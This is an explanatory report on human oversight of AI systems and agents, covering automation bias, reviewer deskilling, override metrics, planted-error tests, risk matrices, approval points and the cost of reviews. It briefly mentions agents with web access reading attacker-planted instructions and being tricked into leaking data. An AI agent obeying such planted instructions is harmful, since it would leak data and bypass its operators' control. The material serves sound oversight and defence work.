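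Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A company has no electorate to consult, but its managers can ask for the same evidence before launch.

Much of his evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, and it predates today's AI agents. It also includes an exception, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. So reviewers can help, but a company can't assume that its own reviewers do.

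### Conditions under which oversight can work

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed and ask what a reviewer needs in order to reduce risk. They propose four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives the person only the appearance of a choice.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and choose an action against it, though this knowledge need not be perfect.
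- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Ofqual's advisory group on exam grades lacked the power to affect the outcome. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, and her inattention contributed to the death. Sterz and colleagues warn that some monitoring work is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, so a company can't solve this just by hiring conscientious people.

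An employer can discourage reviewers from checking a system's output properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

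The four conditions explain many of the failures Green describes, and they don't imply that oversight is hopeless. But they are harder to use as a checklist. A company can check causal power in the system's settings, but it can't tell from a job description whether a reviewer would recognise a subtle error, so it has to test the people who will do the work.

### What experiments have found

The results of such a test depend on what the company expects of its reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding goals. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, where the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The third is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone.

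A supervisor can correct 18 of the refund agent's 30 mistakes and still make the overall results worse. If she also overturns 40 correct decisions, the retailer ends up with 52 mistakes instead of 30.

The largest reviews of experiments measure whether people and AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in a human-in-the-loop arrangement. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

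The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
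| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A company should therefore measure how accurate its reviewers are without the AI before relying on them to correct it. Reviewers who are less accurate than the system may still be worth having, because average accuracy counts a harmless error the same as a disastrous one. A reviewer who adds a few small mistakes but blocks a $50,000 payment to a fraudster has reduced the company's losses.

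More capable AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is not a reliable forecast for any one company's project.

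In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination in hiring and lending through experiments with 1,400 professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI that wasn't, and some received none. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a concern for employers that rely on recruiters to filter out a biased tool's recommendations.

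In all of these studies, the professionals judged recommendations. Approving an AI agent's actions is different, because a step can look reasonable by itself and still be wrong given what the agent did ten steps earlier. The studies are only indirect evidence of how well people catch an agent's errors, so a company that uses agents has more reason to run its own test.

### Why reviewers miss errors

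Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, the refund agent doesn't flag a customer's sixth claim for a broken kettle this year, and the supervisor doesn't check the order history. In an error of commission, the person follows the system's bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, the supervisor approves a refund for a dishwasher when the photograph shows a fridge.

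Even a person who thinks about each case can be swayed by what the system shows them. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about defendants. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. The refund supervisor might similarly focus on a fraud score and forget to ask whether the customer has a legal right to the refund.

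Reviewers grow tired of frequent requests, and they also find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. If 2% of the refund agent's decisions are wrong, a supervisor who reviews all of them sees 49 correct decisions for every mistake, so approving out of habit is nearly always correct.

Reviewers may also have too little time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three people checked student tests that an AI had graded. The participants, who had backgrounds in psychology or computer science, had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded people's experiences, so they don't show which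 approach catches more errors.

Poland's public employment service had several of these problems at once. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they suited the individual. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. More time would have made little difference to advisers whose managers opposed overrides.

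A reviewer may also avoid overruling the system even when no manager has told her to. If she overrules it and it turns out to have been right, the mistake is clearly hers, whereas if she approves a bad output, people also blame the software and everyone who chose it.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A person who no longer does the work may become worse at judging it. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

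The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. A change in the season or in the kind of patients could explain part of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

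| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards.

Both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill. After the Polish doctors' centres introduced AI, the doctors' odds of finding an adenoma without it were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a growth after using AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds (0.76 to 1.12). These ranges overlap, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian study is larger and followed the same doctors through every phase, so a loss as large as the Polish one seems less likely to be typical.

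Both studies measured doctors' skill without AI, which a reviewer needs to recognize a wrong output, but neither tested whether doctors catch the AI's errors. A company can track that skill by giving its reviewers some cases without the AI's answer twice a year and comparing the scores.

### What override rates and response times can reveal

A company's software usually already records the override rate, which is the share of all outputs that reviewers reject or change, and the response time, which is how long reviewers take. IMDA suggests tracking both for AI agents. A low override rate may indicate that reviewers are approving outputs without thinking, and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

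The trouble with the override rate is that it depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and raise no false alarms. They override only 1.2% of outputs. A manager might take that for rubber-stamping, although the reviewers find most of the mistakes. The same 1.2% can also come from very different situations, as these figures for 10,000 outputs show:

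| Errors by the system | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 1.2% | 100% |
| 200 | 120 | 0 | 1.2% | 60% |
| 600 | 120 | 0 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 200 | 20 | 100 | 1.2% | 10% |

In the last case, the reviewers do more harm than good, since they remove 20 errors and add 100.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but thinks it also raises doubts about whether officers used their own judgement. To settle the question, someone would have to check how often the recommendations were wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

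The override rate becomes even less useful if a company sets a target for it. If supervisors must reject at least 5% of the refund agent's decisions and only 2% are wrong, most of their rejections will be mistakes.

Response times are better evidence that a reviewer skipped the material than that she reviewed it carefully. A supervisor who approves a refund four seconds after opening a two-page complaint hasn't read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have studied it or been doing something else. Short times can be legitimate when the case is simple, so the company should compare them with the minimum time needed to read the material.

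IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This works best if the software assigns cases at random. Otherwise, a supervisor who never overrides the system may just be getting easier requests.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure the catch rate, the company needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It can create them by planting errors:

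1. Collect mistakes the system has made before, add variations, and record the correct answer to each.
2. Mix them into the reviewers' queue in the usual format, together with outputs known to be correct.
3. Tell reviewers that the company runs such tests, but not which cases belong to them.
4. Make sure that no planted output can take effect, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Count how many planted errors the reviewers reject, and how many correct outputs.

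Security staff who screen X-ray images already take a version of this test, called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed them. The EDPS recommends the method because it keeps people attentive. It also measures how often they catch the threats. For high-risk systems in the EU, a company that follows the Spanish supervisor's guide would plant errors only in a separate test environment. Reviewers would then know they were being tested, so they would probably score better than they do in their normal work.

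Suppose the refund supervisors catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but with only 50 cases, luck could have moved the result quite far. The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating the plausible range. If p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

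For p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives 0.593 plus or minus 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. In a month with 30 real mistakes, supervisors would then miss between 8 and 16. If they caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Even a perfect score on a very small test proves little, since supervisors who catch ten out of ten could have a true catch rate of 72%.

The company should break the result down by type of error. If the supervisors caught 25 of 30 wrong payments but only 5 of 20 wrong refusals, their overall score would be 60%, even though they missed three-quarters of the wrong refusals, which are the mistakes that hurt customers.

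The retailer also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose the supervisors reject 10 of 200 correct outputs in the test, or 5%. The agent makes about 1,470 correct decisions a month, so at that rate the supervisors would overturn about 74 of them while correcting 18 mistakes. When errors are rare, even careful reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. The retailer could have a second person confirm each rejection before it takes effect.

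The Wilson interval accounts for chance but not for flaws in the test's design. Planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, especially if the person who writes them exaggerates. Planting many at once also makes errors more common than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert. The retailer could check for this by having an expert review ordinary decisions again, but at a 2% error rate the expert would have to recheck about 2,500 to find 50 real mistakes. At six minutes each, that would take 250 hours, whereas reviewing 50 planted errors takes five. A sensible compromise is to plant errors regularly and have an expert recheck a small sample of real decisions.

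### Ways to improve the catch rate

The company can start by asking its reviewers to make fewer decisions. IMDA reports that Tencent's engineers use a coding agent, CodeBuddy, that can read files without approval but must ask before changing them. An approval to edit lasts for one session. Engineers must approve any command that looks suspicious, even if they have approved similar ones before. This should leave them more attention for the risky steps, but Tencent's example doesn't include a measurement of how many bad actions they stop.

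Some experimental evidence supports narrowing what people have to decide. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system offers a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, people and systems were more accurate together when the person could choose only from that set.

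Giving people a separate part of the work is also promising. In the 2024 review, only three experiments divided the task in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts, but the experiments may have differed in other ways.

IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and clear, state the risk, and leave out long logs. Tencent's agent explains complex commands in plain language, for example that a command will make a compressed copy of a database and leave the original unchanged. This helps an engineer who couldn't read the command, but only if the explanation is accurate.

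Studies disagree on whether an AI's explanations help reviewers. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression, and their accuracy fell significantly when the AI recommended the wrong drug with an easy-to-understand explanation. The 2024 review found that explanations had no significant effect on performance, while the 2026 review found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. A clear explanation probably helps when the AI is right but can mislead when it is wrong. The refund agent's request should therefore include the customer's photograph and order history, so that the supervisor can check the agent's explanation against evidence the agent did not write.

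For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write down their reasons before approving or rejecting, but it gives no evidence that this helps them catch more errors. The idea is plausible, because reviewers who have to name the evidence must first look at it. But they may start pasting in the same sentence each time, so someone should read a sample of the reasons. The company should ask for reasons for approvals as well as rejections, because otherwise reviewers can clear their queue faster by approving.

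Reviewers can also make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. The EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage this and that it can reduce automation bias. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, which would cancel most of what the retailer saves by using the refund agent. The retailer could instead do this for 50 requests a month chosen at random, which takes five hours, and record how often supervisors change their minds after seeing the agent's answer.

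A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. If each catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. In practice, they will often miss the same subtle errors, so the gain will be smaller. The EDPS notes that two people who judge a case without knowing each other's decision are less likely to influence one another. When one reviewer just confirms the other's decision, each may assume the other has done the checking.

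Rotating reviewers has weaker support. The EDPS relays a proposal to limit how long people hold oversight roles, so that they don't come to share the interests of the organisation they oversee. That argument comes from political theory. Moving supervisors to other work every hour or two to prevent fatigue is a different measure, and a company should test it separately. Rotation could also make oversight worse if it replaces experienced reviewers with people who don't know the system's usual mistakes.

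Whether training works seems to depend on what people practise. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced the bias. So a slide that tells staff to "stay critical" may do little, while practising on 30 real mistakes could help. According to IMDA, the recruitment software company X0PA trains its customers' staff on specific weaknesses, such as AI agents misreading unusual career paths. Reviewers also need to know the subject. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but can't judge whether the code is robust.

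None of this helps if reviewers are afraid to refuse. The cases from Poland and Australia show how managers can defeat oversight, though they don't prove that protecting reviewers is enough for oversight to work. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less informed and less connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment supports giving reviewers a real choice, but reviewers who feel responsible don't necessarily catch more errors.

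To protect that choice, the retailer could leave refusals out of supervisors' speed targets and have someone outside the sales department settle disputes. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for refusing in good faith, even if the agent turns out to have been right. Managers should then check what happens to people who refuse often, since staff will judge the promise by that.

The company can repeat the planted-error test after each change, but a small improvement may not mean the change worked. If supervisors catch 30 of 50 errors before training and 35 of 50 afterwards, the difference could easily be luck. The company would need about 360 planted errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%. With fewer, it can reliably detect only larger improvements.

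## Matching the amount of oversight to the risk

A reviewer who catches 60% of an AI system's errors is well worth paying when each error costs thousands of pounds, but not when each costs 50p. A company therefore has to decide which projects, and which cases within a project, a reviewer should check. Most published guidance is to match oversight to risk, but some ways of measuring risk can rank projects in the wrong order.

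### Singapore's matrix of probability and severity

PDPC offers companies a grid that plots the probability that a decision will harm a person or an organisation against the severity of that harm. Each project falls into one of four boxes, from low on both to high on both. The company has to define harm for its own business. A hospital would consider the effects of a wrong diagnosis, while a clothing shop might only have to consider the effects of recommending the wrong shirt.

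PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought. The possible harm is a recommendation that doesn't suit the customer. Its severity is low because the customer still decides whether to buy. Its probability could be high or low, depending on how good the system is, but PDPC recommends no human intervention in either case because the severity is low.

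PDPC calls this a simple illustration and doesn't work through a case with severe harm. Two managers might agree that a harm is severe but unlikely and still disagree about whether a person should approve each decision.

In a footnote, PDPC adds that a company may also consider whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether the company can reverse the harm, whether the person affected can obtain redress, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. For example, nobody could approve each trade in high-speed financial trading, and PDPC considers it impractical for a person to approve a driverless car's decisions.

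A company shouldn't assume a system is low-risk just because people can't feasibly review its decisions. A driverless car, for example, can still kill someone, so it needs a different safeguard. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control and have enough information to make meaningful decisions. Where human control isn't possible, the system should let the person shut it down safely.

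### What a risk matrix gets wrong

In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a mathematical critique of risk matrices. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rates a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

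Suppose a company counts a probability above 5% as high and a loss above £1,000 as severe:

| Project | Chance of an error | Loss per error | Box in the matrix | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | £1,100 | High probability, high severity | £66 |
| B | 4% | £50,000 | Low probability, high severity | £2,000 |
| C | 4% | £900 | Low probability, low severity | £36 |
| D | 8% | £100 | High probability, low severity | £8 |

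The company would give project A the most attention, although B loses 30 times as much on average. It would also put D ahead of C, although C loses more than four times as much. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military safety standard similarly reverses the ranking of two fuel-leak hazards.

Cox showed that the ranking can be worse than a random one when likely harms tend to be small and severe harms tend to be rare. This pattern is quite common, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) notes in its account of his paper, and a company's AI projects may well follow it. A chatbot might make trivial mistakes every day, while an agent that pays suppliers seldom makes a mistake but can lose a lot of money when it does.

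Cox also doubted that people can classify severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A company can reduce disagreements by defining "high" in numbers and having two people rate each project separately, but the raters may still guess differently about a system that nobody has used yet.

The matrix is still partly useful. Cox proposed a minimum standard called weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be greater than every risk in the bottom one. The matrix in the example meets this standard because any project that is high on both axes loses more than £50 per case on average (5% of £1,000), and any project that is low on both loses less than £50. The company can use those two boxes to sort projects quickly, but it should estimate the losses for projects in the other two so that it doesn't overlook project B.

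The company also needs to consider volume. Project C loses only £36 per case, but if the system handles 10,000 cases a month, the monthly loss is £360,000.

### Risk factors and approval points for agents

IMDA lists factors that affect how likely an AI agent is to fail, the impact of a failure, or both. The table gives examples based on that list.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
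|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Uses only public information | Uses customers' personal data and can store it between sessions |
| Scope of action | Impact | Reads a database | Changes the database |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules a meeting | Emails people outside the company |
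| Access to external systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Browses the web or sends data to other companies' systems |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Picks out action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced policy on sharing data |
| External provider | Likelihood | The company built the agent and can inspect it | The supplier discloses little about it |
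| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents make decisions together and pass work to one another |

External access counts twice because an agent with web access can leak data and can also read a page where an attacker has planted instructions. IMDA doesn't assign weights to the factors or combine them into a score. The factors are most useful for finding what to change. If an agent's main risk comes from web access it doesn't need, the company can remove the access instead of hiring someone to watch the agent.

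IMDA also suggests four kinds of action for which an agent should stop and wait for a person's approval:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could make the company liable.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
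- Actions that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A company that applied the list literally could end up requiring too many approvals. Nobody can unsend an email, so an agent that answers customers would need approval for every reply, even "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday". The company could instead require approval only for replies that promise money or reject a complaint. The test for unusual behaviour is also useful because it can stop actions that nobody thought to list, and it should seldom interrupt routine work.

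Approval can take different forms. IMDA suggests a simple yes or no for a request to open a database. For a complicated task, having a person edit the agent's plan before the work starts may be more productive. The system should refuse an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable or the company has no approval policy for it.

### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

Before its IT agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. IMDA describes the resulting tiers:

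| Tier | Share of requests | Risk | Examples | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | The person who asked confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of ledger accounts | An engineer approves the agent's diagnosis and proposed fix before anything runs |
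| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releasing software, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work without the agent |

For each action in tier 1, the agent records how it classified the request and how confident it was, so the auditor can look for requests that belonged in a higher tier. Dayos plans to reconsider automating some tier 3 work once it has validated better safeguards, such as agents that check one another and software that detects unusual activity as it happens.

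The method is easy to copy because it sorts types of request in advance and gives people a specific job in each tier. But asking the requester to confirm is a weak check on some requests, since an impostor who wants a colleague's password reset will confirm the agent's proposal.

It can also be hard to tell which tier a task belongs in. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, but granting someone access often means changing their permissions. A company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but by then the person may have read a confidential file, such as a list of salaries.

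The agent decides how urgent and complex each request is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, it may act without asking an engineer. Dayos could guard against this by giving the agent an account that cannot change security settings. IMDA's description doesn't include error rates for the tiers, so readers can't tell from it whether the boundaries between them are in the right place.

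### When a review pays for itself

A company can check its choices with a calculation. Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error, L the average loss from an error that nobody catches, d the share of errors that a review catches, and c the cost of one review.

Without reviews, the company loses p × L on an average case. If it reviews every case, it pays c each time and still loses p × (1 − d) × L from the errors its reviewers miss. Reviewing every case is therefore cheaper when:

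p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that an average review prevents. Suppose a British insurer uses AI for four kinds of work:

| Project | p | L | d | c | Loss prevented per review | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding small overpayments | 2% | £40 | 60% | £1.50 | £0.48 | A person checks a sample |
| Changing live software | 1% | £200,000 | 60% | £150 | £1,200 | An engineer approves every change |
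| Summarising internal meetings | Not measured | Very small | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Light route with a few standing rules |
| Screening job applicants | 5% | £100 to the insurer | 60% | £5 | £3 | A recruiter reviews every rejection |

If the insurer makes 10,000 small refunds a month, reviewing them all would cost £15,000 and prevent £4,800 of losses. Checking 400 at random would cost £600. The sample wouldn't prevent many losses directly, but it would show whether the agent was getting worse. At the usual error rate, reviewers should find about five errors in the sample. A full review would break even if 6.25% of refunds were wrong, and at that rate reviewers would find about 15 errors in the sample. The insurer could pause the agent and look for the cause if the number reaches 15.

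It could also review the larger refunds individually. With the same error and catch rates, a review pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than £125.

For software changes, each review costs £150 and prevents £1,200 of losses, a net gain of £1,050. The insurer can make this decision without a precise catch rate, because reviews would cover their cost even if engineers caught only 7.5% of the faults. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 70% would still save another £200 per change.

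The formula leaves out false alarms. If engineers wrongly reject 5% of good changes and each delay costs £2,000, that adds about £99 to the average cost of a review, but reviews of software changes still save more than they cost. If reviewers wrongly stop 5% of correct refunds and each complaint costs £10 to sort out, the refund reviews lose the insurer slightly more than they save, even before counting the reviewers' pay.

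The insurer doesn't need to do the calculation for summaries of routine meetings. Measuring the error rate would cost more than the errors, and the people who attended can correct the text.

Applicant screening shows why the insurer shouldn't use the formula for every decision. If the insurer wrongly rejects a good applicant, it can usually hire someone nearly as good, so its own losses are too small to justify the £5 review. But the applicant may lose a job, and UK law requires either meaningful human involvement or the safeguards for automated decisions. Because the harm to applicants can be serious and hard for them to detect, the insurer has a recruiter review each rejection before sending it. X0PA, the recruitment software company, also keeps people responsible for consequential decisions, with human checks at shortlisting and final selection.

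### What oversight costs

A review can cost more than the AI's own work. The consultancy McKinsey puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking, according to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by a technology officer at the database company MongoDB. A later McKinsey report repeats the figure, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*.

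The figure originally comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide to the economics of agents. McKinsey gives it for a type of task, customer service in banking, without naming a bank or publishing its method. It says that tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for, "frequently" make up 20 to 25% of costs. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total cost is smaller.

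A large share of an AI project's cost going to oversight doesn't show that the company has too much of it. Suppose an agent's tokens cost £1 per case and oversight costs £3, or 75% of the total. If the price of tokens halves, oversight's share rises to 86%, although the reviewers are doing the same work. The share could also fall if spending on tokens grows. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that banks' spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of their total labour costs.

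A company learns more from the cost of one review. In another of McKinsey's examples, an agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 for each additional customer. McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of cases in this kind of work. If oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the extra $2, one review costs roughly $7 to $15. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different examples.

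An AI agent can save money even when oversight is expensive. McKinsey estimates that the total cost of opening an account could fall from about $50–$150 per customer to about $10–$30, including the cost of the people who supervise the agents. It recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and reviews are simpler.

A company can cut costs by checking samples instead of every output. The Tribune reports that McKinsey urges caution about this in regulated banking work, because the decision affects compliance and risk as well as efficiency. The published evaluations that McKinsey cites support this caution, since the least consistent system gave a different answer to the same input about one time in four.

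### Where the calculation misleads

The insurer may not know p when it launches a system. Suppose its first 100 software changes cause no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or as low as 0.1%. At 0.1%, a review prevents £120 of losses and costs £150, so the insurer wastes £30. At 3%, skipping the review costs the insurer £3,450 on average. The insurer should therefore review every change until it has more evidence.

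Average losses can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose one software change in a million would cause a £50 million loss and bankrupt the insurer. A review that catches 60% of such faults prevents an average loss of only £30 per change, less than the review costs. But with 2,000 changes a year, the chance of bankruptcy over ten years without the review is about 2%. The insurer's leaders may refuse to accept that risk however much money it would save, and they should set a separate limit on the largest loss a project can cause.

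Errors can be correlated, with one fault affecting many cases. If an update makes the refund agent pay everyone twice, the error rate from an ordinary month no longer applies. A review is then worth more than the formula's estimate, because a reviewer who spots one double payment can stop the rest. If a reviewer checks one refund in 25 as it happens and catches 60% of the errors in those checked, the insurer would discover the fault after about 42 wrong refunds, on average. If the reviewer looks only at the end of the month, the agent could make thousands of wrong refunds first.

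Losses to other people often don't appear in the company's accounts. The insurer could include the applicant's lost wages in L, which would make it more willing to pay for reviews. But it would struggle to put a fair price on discrimination, and it shouldn't accept discrimination just because preventing it costs more than the estimated loss.

The catch rate can fall as reviewers get more work. Suppose a reviewer who checks 50 cases a day catches 60% of errors, but one who checks 150 catches only 15%. If 2% of cases contain errors, the first reviewer catches an average of 0.6 errors a day and the second catches 0.45. The extra 100 reviews cost money and reduce the number of errors caught. The insurer needs to measure the catch rate at the workload it plans to give its reviewers.

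### Competing views on how much oversight is enough

Some companies want a person to make every consequential decision. Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, said that "all judgments remain with our team", according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. A person may have information the system lacks, such as why an applicant's income fell last year, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. Companies can still save time when agents gather the evidence and people make the decisions. McKinsey has seen banks cut the human time spent investigating suspicious transactions by more than 40% this way.

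A person can be responsible for a decision without having much influence over it. The company has to define "consequential", and a broad definition could give reviewers more cases than they can handle.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, want the amount of oversight to depend on a project's risk. They rate that risk by how much the AI influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In their examples, a bank's loan approvals are high risk, so a loan officer keeps control. Predictions about which students may fail are medium-high risk, so a teacher or counsellor reviews them before acting. Scheduling patients' appointments is low to medium risk, so staff monitor the system and step in when something goes wrong.

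Kandikatla and Radeljić also consider whether anyone could detect an error before it causes harm, a factor that PDPC's matrix leaves out. A patient may notice that a clinic has booked an appointment for a Sunday, but a rejected borrower can't see that the bank's model misread a payslip.

But their scheme uses a risk matrix, so it can have the problems Cox described. They illustrate it with scenarios but don't test whether it leads to better decisions. They also suggest that a self-driving car's collision avoidance needs a person's confirmation or strict human authority, but a person who has to confirm an emergency stop may not respond until after the crash.

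The Business Times piece supports matching oversight to risk and suggests that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. This is a good test to apply before adding an approval step. A suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient may need human judgement, while assembling documents with tightly limited permissions may not. The piece also notes that a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit or accountability.

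In The Straits Times' *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough when AI starts acting* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a specialist in human-centred AI, and Brian Lim, who runs the company Wisma AI, argue that people should set and test limits on what a system can do instead of approving every action. People can't approve every turn an autonomous vehicle makes, but they can decide where it may drive and under what conditions. Lee and Lim would let an assistant spend $20 on stationery without asking, but would want to approve a $20,000 purchase.

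IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

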